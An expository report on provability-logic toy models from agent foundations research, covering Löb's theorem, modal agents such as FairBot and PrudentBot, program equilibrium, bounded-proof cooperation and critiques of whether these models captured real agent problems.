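# Whether provability-logic toy models captured the agent problems they formalized

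## Four questions about agents and the logic used to pose them

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of how an agent should reason and decide, including about itself and other agents. Much of the early work used toy models, which are simplified formal settings meant to keep the essential difficulty of an informal problem and drop the rest. From about 2010, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and on the discussion site LessWrong built many of these models out of mathematical logic. The agents in them were programs that search for proofs or consult idealized oracles. Critics replied that the puzzles were about logic rather than agents.

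The standard theory of rational choice treats the agent as separate from its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when the agent is part of its world, compares the standard agent to someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons, sees pictures on a screen, and can hold the whole game in his head without thinking about himself. An agent that is part of its world, and shares it with other agents, has no such clear inputs and outputs, can't hold the whole world in its head, and has to reason about itself. This raises four questions that the standard theory hardly addresses.

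### The questions in everyday terms

One question is whether two agents who will meet only once, and who can each read the other's complete instructions beforehand, can cooperate safely, meaning that neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the hope of a way out to Anatol Rapoport. He argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate, because they will reason alike and each can expect the other to match its choice. Whether similar reasoning is enough for that is very controversial. Access to the other player's instructions gives a stronger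 basis for cooperation, and in the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore considered players who swap their full code before the game starts, a setup later called an open-source game. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe, but two such programs that differ in some trivial detail of encoding will defect against each other. The hard part is to stay safe while cooperating with a wider range of programs.

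Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does? Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) imagines a machine, Deep Thought 1.0, that takes an action only if it can show that the consequences are good on balance. One possible action is to build Deep Thought 2.0. Because 2.0 has greater powers of deduction, 1.0 cannot work out each thing it will do. Instead, 1.0 has to approve the design on the general grounds that 2.0 has the same goals, acts only on what it has deduced, and deduces reliably. The reliability condition is the troublesome one, even when the successor is no cleverer than the original. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* considers a chain of agents, each of which builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, and asks how the first can be confident that the later ones still have its goals.

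How does an agent judge actions it will not take? Suppose an agent that cares only about money may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both. It should take the ten. To see that, it has to compare the ten with the five, but an agent that understands its own workings well enough may already know that it won't take the five. The usual method computes an action's expected value on the condition that the agent takes it. *Embedded Agency* points out that this calculation divides by zero when the condition has zero probability. People take the ten without any trouble, so it is surprising that a method for making the choice is so hard to write down.

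The last question is how agents can model others who are modelling them. If two programs each try to decide by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. One could instead look for a pair of choices that are each a sensible response to the other. Barasz and colleagues note that many interesting cases have several such pairs, or none, so the search does not yield a procedure that a program could follow. An agent is also smaller than the world it is in, so it cannot store a complete model of that world, especially when the world contains another agent of the same size.

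### How the questions became logic

Game theorists had discussed cooperation between programs for decades before MIRI took it up using provability logic. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two programs which each look for a proof of the other's cooperation will both find one, and Barasz and colleagues built a general theory on his result. In March 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced LaVictoire's notes, written to explain why so many of the institute's papers cited a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He answered briefly that the theorem displays, in a basic form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A contributor to the forum discussion *Löb's Theorem* dates the period of major focus on the subject to "maybe 2011 to 2016", with a question mark, and adds that it mattered much less once there was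 an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both explicit enough that a machine can check whether a given list of formulas is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers. A few of its axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

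Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every symbol, formula and proof, so that "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers, which PA can express. The text of a program and the record of its run can be numbered too, so "Program X, given the code of program Y, outputs *cooperate*" is also a statement of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues define agents as formulas instead of programs. Each agent X is a formula with one gap, which is filled by the code number of its opponent Y, and X cooperates with Y if the resulting sentence is true of the natural numbers. Predicting what an agent does then means proving theorems.

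Self-reference requires little special machinery. The recursion theorem, covered in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on computability, shows that any program can be given access to its own code, even in a programming language with no command for this. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for formulas. For any property of numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has the property. People often describe such a sentence as one that "says of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against this description, because the lemma guarantees only that the sentence and the claim have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

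### The box, Gödel and Löb

Write □P for "there is a proof of P in PA". Provability logic is the modal logic of this box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, the box obeys three conditions, for any sentences P and Q:

- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- PA proves □P → □□P.

PA does not prove every instance of a natural fourth principle, □P → P (if P has a proof, then P is true). These instances, one for every sentence P, form the soundness schema. They are all true nonetheless, because PA proves only truths about the natural numbers.

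Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but the consistency of PA can still be established by other means. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1, which trivially proves the consistency of PA but not its own.

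Now, ¬□⊥ is logically the same as □⊥ → ⊥, which is a member of the soundness schema. So Gödel's theorem shows that PA fails to prove one particular member. Löb dealt with all of them, in answer to a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. His theorem: if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The only soundness statements within PA's reach are the useless ones, where P already has a proof. The theorem also holds inside PA, and in that form it is the characteristic axiom of provability logic:

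□(□P → P) → □P

For the proof, suppose that PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). L means roughly "if this sentence has a proof, then P".

1. PA proves L → (□L → P). Boxing this and distributing the box gives □L → (□□L → □P).
2. PA also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By the supposition, □P → P. Hence PA proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore □L.
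5. From □L and step 3, PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, any system that contains PA and proves its own full soundness schema also proves every sentence, so it is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in a consistent system containing PA therefore cannot prove, within that system, that its own reasoning is sound. This is the source of the Löbian obstacle, the result that an agent acting only on proofs cannot directly approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

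The theorem can also help an agent. Suppose a program has the rule "if PA proves that I do A, do A". Let P be the statement that the program does A. The rule makes □P → P true, and PA can prove this from the code. So by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the program does A. Modal agents, programs whose moves depend on provability formulas about their opponents, reach mutual cooperation by a two-player version of this argument. The argument works for any action A, whether or not A is sensible.

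### Problem, formalization and artifact

In this report, the problem is the informal question, such as whether to trust a successor. The formalization is the exact puzzle a researcher substitutes for it, such as which soundness statements a system proves. An artifact of the formalism is a difficulty or solution that disappears when a researcher changes the formal tool but keeps the same problem.

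In physics, a block on a frictionless plane tilted at an angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall, whatever the block weighs. With friction of coefficient μ, a sliding block accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ). The frictionless solution survives, since it is nearly right for small μ and the weight still makes no difference. By contrast, a person standing still on a level frictionless floor can't start to walk. Throwing a shoe backwards would get them moving, but a little friction makes such remedies unnecessary, so the difficulty was an artifact of the model. If the original question was why a crate stays put on a loading ramp, the frictionless plane can't answer it, because friction holds the crate in place and without it every crate slides on every slope.

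The same questions apply to each of the logical toy models:

1. Does the difficulty survive a change of tool?
2. Does the solution survive it?
3. Did the model omit what made the informal problem hard?

The questions can have different answers, since a real difficulty may have a solution that only works in logic. The third question is needed because two tools can share an idealization. Newton's forces and the conservation of energy give the same speed for a block at the foot of a frictionless plane, but their agreement isn't evidence that a crate slowed by friction would reach that speed. Proof-searching agents and agents with oracles may likewise agree because both have unlimited computing power, or an exact description of their situation that no real agent would have.

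Replacing PA with another system of arithmetic is too small a change to count as a different tool. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same provability logic holds for every theory that has a modest amount of induction, can handle exponentiation, and proves no false claims of a certain simple existential kind, so Löb's theorem still applies.

Changing the definition of proof can do more, but the result is not always useful. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant in which a proof of P counts only if no proof of not-P has a smaller code number. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet PA proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense. Since 0 ≠ 1 has a proof, PA needs only to check the finitely many numbers up to that proof's code number for a proof of 0 = 1, because any later one would not count. This is not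 reassuring, since the check does not rule out a later contradiction. An agent that gained confidence in itself this way would owe its solution entirely to the definition of proof.

A more serious doubt is whether provability can stand for what an agent knows or believes. In the logic of knowledge, □P → P is normally an axiom, because nobody can know a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it misguided to compare the strength of provability and knowledge or to combine them in one modal system. Adding the axiom to provability logic would make every statement provable, by Löb's theorem. Modeling an agent's confidence as provability is therefore a substantial choice, and it brings Löb's theorem into the model.

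Readers of LaVictoire's notes on LessWrong raised this almost at once. One asked why anybody should think that agents work deductively, when nothing in artificial intelligence or cognitive science indicated it. Another pointed out that numerical methods often handle particular cases of problems that are intractable in pure mathematics, and asked why the answer had to exist at the level of logic. LaVictoire replied to the second that it is easier to prove theorems about deterministic objects in formal systems. He compared the approach to looking first under the streetlight, an image critics later used to charge that researchers had chosen problems to suit their tools. He hoped that many of the phenomena would persist once researchers added randomness and limits on computation. As evidence he cited a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, under which programs can still cooperate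 if the bounds are large enough. That result tests one idealization, unlimited search, but the programs still decide by searching for proofs, so it would hardly satisfy the reader who doubted that agents work deductively.

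## Cooperation between programs that can prove things about each other

Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each player 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. In the open-source version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and outputs either *cooperate* or *defect*.

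Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave this setup a standard form. In his example, two programmers submit programs that decide whether to open private disk space to public use. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's move is to submit a program, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

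Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 point against one that always defects. Tennenholtz showed that players can also cooperate in equilibrium if both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

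The same method works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any game, each player has a payoff they can secure even if all the others try to minimize it. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome of the players' (possibly randomized) strategies that gives everyone at least this much. The players all submit the same program, which plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something else. With the payoffs above, each player can secure 1, so in one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates with probability 0.6, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Program equilibria therefore include fair cooperation, but also mutual defection and a range of lopsided deals.

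The exact-copy program, which Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot, needs more coordination than it appears to. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that two economists independently proposed it in the 1980s. J. V. Howard wrote it in the programming language BASIC, and Preston McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory. The two programs embody the same idea but would have defected against each other. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but the designers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other.

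### Agents defined by what PA can prove

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Write X(Y) for the statement that X cooperates with Y. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

FairBot is the simplest interesting example of a modal agent. In general, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ of provability logic and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

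X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

Every statement about Z on the right must be inside a box, so X acts only on what PA can prove about Z's moves against X and against the agents on the list. An agent with an empty list has rank 0, and any other agent has a higher rank than every agent on its list. This prevents circular definitions.

The boxes ensure that every match between modal agents has a definite result, which depends only on their formulas. Without a box, the rule "do whatever the opponent does" allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection when it plays itself, and the rule "do the opposite of what the opponent does" has no consistent outcome against itself. When every reference to the opponent is inside a box, a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

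The wording of an opponent's source code also doesn't matter to a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two opponents can be proved in PA to act alike against every program, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but defects against a reworded copy.

### Two FairBots

FairBot can't cooperate with a defector, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA proves only truths about the natural numbers. Barasz and colleagues call an agent with this kind of safety unexploitable.

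The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Suppose the two are written differently, say in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Hence PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
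3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So the proof that each FairBot searches for exists, and both programs cooperate. Neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite regress of simulations. The argument assumes nothing about their source code except that each program implements FairBot's rule.

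FairBots don't need the same axioms to cooperate. One that searches for proofs in PA+1 (PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent) cooperates with one that searches in PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough for the Löb argument. To be unexploitable, however, a FairBot needs true axioms. If an opponent cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction, the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

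Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks just as self-consistent. Barasz and colleagues explain that they do so because FairBot requires positive proof before it cooperates. The outcome reverses if defection is the move that needs a proof. Suppose an agent defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. This rule sounds more lenient than FairBot's, but when the agent meets its own copy, the rule amounts to "if PA proves that I defect, defect", so by Löb's theorem both defect.

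### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot always cooperates and FairBot would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Some readers may see this as decency rather than a fault. Barasz and colleagues respond with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by infecting friends. The case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

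Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. When it plays a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, because PA cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. But showing that PA cannot prove this statement amounts to showing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can complete the argument in one line.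 If PrudentBot made both checks in PA, it would never find the proof it needs and would defect against its own copy.

PrudentBot would cooperate with more opponents if it used an even stronger system for this check, built by adding further consistency axioms one after another. It would still be safe, because its safety depends on the proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

### Working out a match by levels

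One can find the result of a match without writing any proofs by using a mathematical structure called a Kripke frame. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this method to settling a question of ordinary logic with a truth table. The frame has levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement is either true or false at each level, and □P is true at a level if P is true at all lower levels.

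Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed statement holds there, even □⊥, the claim that PA proves a contradiction. From level 1 upwards □⊥ fails, because ⊥ is false at level 0. The low levels are only steps in the calculation, and the result of a match is the one that persists at all sufficiently high levels. Such a result always exists. Once P fails at some level, □P fails at every higher level, so a boxed statement can switch from true to false but never back. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact to show that a modal agent's move changes only finitely often as the level rises.

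In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the move of the agent named first comes first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | Both cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | Both defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates |

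When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates at level 0 because there is no lower level at which the other could have defected. At level 1, each cooperates because the other cooperated at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, because there are no lower levels at which DefectBot could defect. From level 1 on, DefectBot has defected at a lower level, so FairBot defects.

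PrudentBot takes one level longer with CooperateBot. Its check that an opponent X defects against DefectBot is □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)), because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so ¬X(DefectBot) is false and the part inside the outer box reduces to □⊥, which holds only at level 0. The check therefore passes at levels 0 and 1 and fails from level 2, where PrudentBot starts to defect.

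The levels also explain the point about the stronger system. PA proves a statement of this kind when it holds at every level, and PA+1 proves it when it holds at every level from 1 upwards. PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate with DefectBot at level 0 and defect at all higher levels, so PA+1 can prove that they defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot.

LaVictoire and colleagues provide a Haskell program that calculates the outcomes of such matches efficiently. It is fast because it starts with the agents' modal formulas, which an agent given arbitrary source code would not have.

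### Is there a best modal agent?

Barasz and colleagues prove that something like PrudentBot's check on a third party is unavoidable. Any rank-0 agent that PA proves to cooperate with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent X can use only what PA proves about the opponent's move against X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot.

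Most of their other results on optimality are negative. No program does best against every opponent, because for each program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The problem remains even among modal agents, which can't react to the wording of code. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards behaviour that a sensible agent avoids.

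Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia-style introduction to these agents, describes PrudentBot as dominating FairBot. If that means doing at least as well against every opponent, the claim is false. Take a modal agent that cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This agent cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates back and gets 2. It defects against PrudentBot, which also defects and gets 1. So PrudentBot is better only given some view about which opponents are likely. Barasz and colleagues expect agents to meet unconditional cooperators and defectors, and agents that respond to predictions, but not TrollBots. They leave open whether a formal criterion can capture this judgement.

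Restricting attention to modal opponents causes a different problem, because a criterion that counted only them would rate JustBot as safe when it isn't. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*, whatever X does to JustBot. An opponent that recognizes FairBot's exact code, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else will exploit JustBot. No modal agent can, because modal agents respond only to behaviour and JustBot acts exactly as FairBot does against every opponent.

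Modal agents also have limited foresight. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow opponents called WaitFairBot, with a number K that sets the delay. WaitFairBot defects from level 0 to level K, just as DefectBot does. Above level K, it cooperates if the other agent has cooperated at every level from K on. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection by some level. If K is larger than that level, the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot starts checking its behavior, so it fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot. They only sketch the proof because the full version would have been too long for the section.

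None of this rules out every useful notion of optimality, and they listed finding one as an open problem. A later commenter on Arbital's article thought the evidence pointed against any deeply useful notion. The commenter had switched to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, for most of their thinking about decision theory, and now saw modal combat as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts.

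### What the model establishes and what it assumes

Howard and McAfee's programs, which only compared texts, already had difficulty cooperating safely with programs other than their own copies, so the difficulty does not come from provability logic. Any program that has to decide which unfamiliar opponents are safe will face it in some form. FairBot and PrudentBot show that it can be overcome, since they are unexploitable and still cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs. Barasz and colleagues present the theorems as a proof that a better approach to decisions is possible, not that it is practical, and they decline to conclude that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

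LaVictoire and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code their most artificial assumption. They defend it as a limiting case, because agents who meet normally have some information about each other from outside the game. But the safety guarantee holds only when the exchange is perfectly reliable. If an opponent displays FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, FairBot finds a valid proof that the displayed program will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

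The remaining benefit depends on how common such fraud is. Suppose every opponent displays FairBot's code, but only a fraction q of them run it and the rest defect. FairBot then gets 2q on average, while DefectBot gets 1 whether or not the displayed code is genuine. With these payoffs, FairBot still does better than DefectBot if more than half of the opponents run the code they display. Cooperation based on readable code can therefore be beneficial under imperfect transparency, but FairBot is no longer unexploitable, which was the property that made the result striking.

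The model also assumes unlimited proof search. FairBot has to defect when no proof exists, but a program that checks possible proofs one by one can never establish that none exists. Against DefectBot it would search forever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore treat the agents as consulting an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof. Limiting proof length avoids the endless search, but Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might still be intractably long.

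The prisoner's dilemma avoids a further difficulty because it offers one obvious deal that treats both players equally. In games with several acceptable outcomes, the players have to agree on which one to aim for. The unequal equilibrium described earlier gives one player 1.2 and the other 2.4. If each designer submits a program that cooperates only on terms that give its own side 2.4, no terms satisfy both and the programs defect, even though each can analyze the other perfectly. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, and provide no insight into how to resolve it. They find it harder still to imagine how readable code would produce a settlement when three players must divide a prize by majority agreement.

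Modal agents fail at some games for the simpler reason that they are deterministic. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so each player needs to be unpredictable. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that letting modal agents randomize their moves restores the usual equilibrium, in which each face comes up half the time. This failure is an artifact of the formalism, since a small change to the agents removes it. The bargaining problem is different because the players would face the same choice between deals whatever method they used to predict each other.

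### The 2013 exchange

In 2013, before the paper appeared, Jacob Steinhardt questioned how much the work on modal agents showed. He was then a graduate student, and Barasz and colleagues thank him for comments. MIRI had argued that scientific research is inefficient enough to leave important problems within easy reach of newcomers, and had cited its own progress as evidence. Steinhardt replied that this work studied a form of decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else used, so it was no surprise that new results were easy to prove. He compared it to making up mathematical objects and investigating their properties, which he had done for fun in high school. He found it interesting to formalize decision theory in terms of code, but he thought quick progress in a field the researchers had invented themselves was no evidence about research in general.

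FairBot and its relatives came out of MIRI's circle, but economists and computer scientists had been studying games between programs since the 1980s. In 2011, Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had published an attempt to go beyond comparing the programs' texts. People outside MIRI have also used the agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation with itself from Löb's theorem in an appendix, although one appendix is slight evidence that the theory is useful.

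Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the modal-agents paper, largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that this was a toy problem on which one should expect fast progress. He thought that, with a nice theorem at the end, the paper would not be very unusual in theoretical computer science, apart from its unfashionable use of mathematical logic. He was more willing to defend MIRI's wider work on decision theory, which he called a clear step forward on a very idiosyncratic problem, though he thought there was a reasonable case for working on that problem. The modal-agents paper fits his description of a toy problem. The cooperation of two FairBots takes five lines to prove once Löb's theorem is available, and the paper lists bargaining and probabilistic reasoning, which matter more for realistic agents, as open problems.

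## Cooperation when proof search is limited or replaced

A real program can't search for proofs forever, as FairBot may need to, but it can stop at a limit and defect if it hasn't found a proof. Two FairBots limited in this way might no longer cooperate, because the proof they need could always be just past the limit.

### Proofs of bounded length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that two agents that each cooperate if they can prove the other will cooperate still do so when the length of their proofs is limited, if the limit is large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the result in 2019. Critch measures proof length in characters, not lines, because a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store. His proof system can be Peano arithmetic with binary numerals and abbreviations.

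□ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters". FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Only finitely many strings are that short, so the program always halts.

Two copies of FairBotₖ defect if k is too small for any useful proof, but they cooperate if k is large enough. Most people expect them to defect for large k too, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so both searches should run out without finding a proof. Critch guessed wrong himself, and when he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

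The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees a proof without limiting its length. Critch's version concerns a family of statements p(k), one for each number k, and a length allowance f(k) that can grow with k:

*If there is a proof that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then for some threshold K there is a proof that p(k) holds for every k > K.*

How fast the allowance f(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when one turns it into a proof that such a proof exists. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional to the original length in provers designed for easy checking. In that case f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because writing k itself takes about log k binary digits.

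The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a second limit on proof length, g(k), that grows faster than log k but slower than f(k). The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. Combining it with a proof that it exists gives a proof of p(k), which fits within f(k) characters once k is large.
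2. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. So if ψ(k) has a short proof, p(k) holds, and this is just what ψ(k) asserts. The argument covers all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
3. Filling in one particular k turns this into a proof of ψ(k) with roughly 2N + log k characters. For large k that is less than g(k), so ψ(k) does have a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

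Let p(k) be the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its own copy. FairBotₖ's code guarantees that □ₖp(k) → p(k). Here f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k, so the copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

Critch also proves a version for programs with different code and different limits on proof search. Each program must cooperate whenever it can prove that the other does, and must search further when the other's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are large enough. So the cooperation of FairBots does not depend on unlimited search, which was a convenience.

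### How large the limit has to be

Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it, and the examples in the literature give only a loose sense of its scale. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider the much simpler task of proving that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few for the proof, and they are confident that a billion, or around 200,000 pages, would be enough.

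Finding the proof is a bigger obstacle than storing it. The programs in the paper try every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A program could instead try the likeliest proofs first. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs start with the proof of their own mutual cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second. The theorem allows this because it doesn't depend on the order of the search. But a designer who puts that proof first must already have a good idea which opponent the program will meet, and the point of using proofs was to avoid tailoring programs to expected opponents. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for differently written opponents. They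 conjecture that bounded FairBots can reach cooperation on an ordinary retail computer by using the heuristics of existing proof software, but they list this as an open problem.

Much of the rest of the unlimited theory is also unproven for bounded programs. One example from Critch and colleagues is CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. With unlimited search, its match against FairBot can be worked out by levels in two lines. At level 0 FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. From level 1 on FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot exploits CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same result for bounded search but could not prove it. A proof would have to show that one program's search fails and that the other program can't prove that it fails.

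PrudentBot, the agent Barasz and colleagues preferred, relies on similar reasoning. Bounded search preserves the main result, but whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists was another open problem in 2022.

### Two lenient programs that defect

Barasz and colleagues had already noted that, with unlimited search, two copies of a lenient rule like CUPOD's defect against each other. Critch and colleagues prove the same for bounded search when k is large, even though CUPOD never defects against a cooperator if its proof system is sound. The derivation takes two lines:

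1. By its code, if CUPOD has a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its copy, it defects against its copy.
2. By the bounded Löb theorem, for every large enough k, it defects against its copy.

In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with a researcher of these games, Filan (2026) describes writing such a program as setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so a designer should take care to set up the good one.

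Critch and colleagues presented the FairBot version to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% conjectured that the search would run out and the program would defect. Their usual reason was that a proof about the other program would have to contain a proof about the first, and so on. This reasoning fails because a proof can establish a general fact about both programs without going through their searches step by step. People's intuitions about such programs are therefore unreliable, even when the code is only a few lines long.

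Critch and colleagues take this as a warning that two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If both open their records, they could reason their way into defecting, so they should first adopt a rule more like FairBot's. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem requires more than self-fulfilling expectations. In a bank run, for example, panic and calm can both be self-fulfilling. Löb's theorem yields a single outcome because the programs act on proof of one particular move and do the opposite in every other case, and few institutions have a rule that strict.

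A randomized FairBot has been offered as evidence that the results don't depend on the rigidity of logic. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. This shows that the programs' moves can be random, but their beliefs still come from proofs, so it doesn't show what happens when those beliefs are uncertain.

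### Simulation in place of proof

The simplest way to find out what another program will do is to run it, but if two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this regress with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result.

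When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Every program earlier in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

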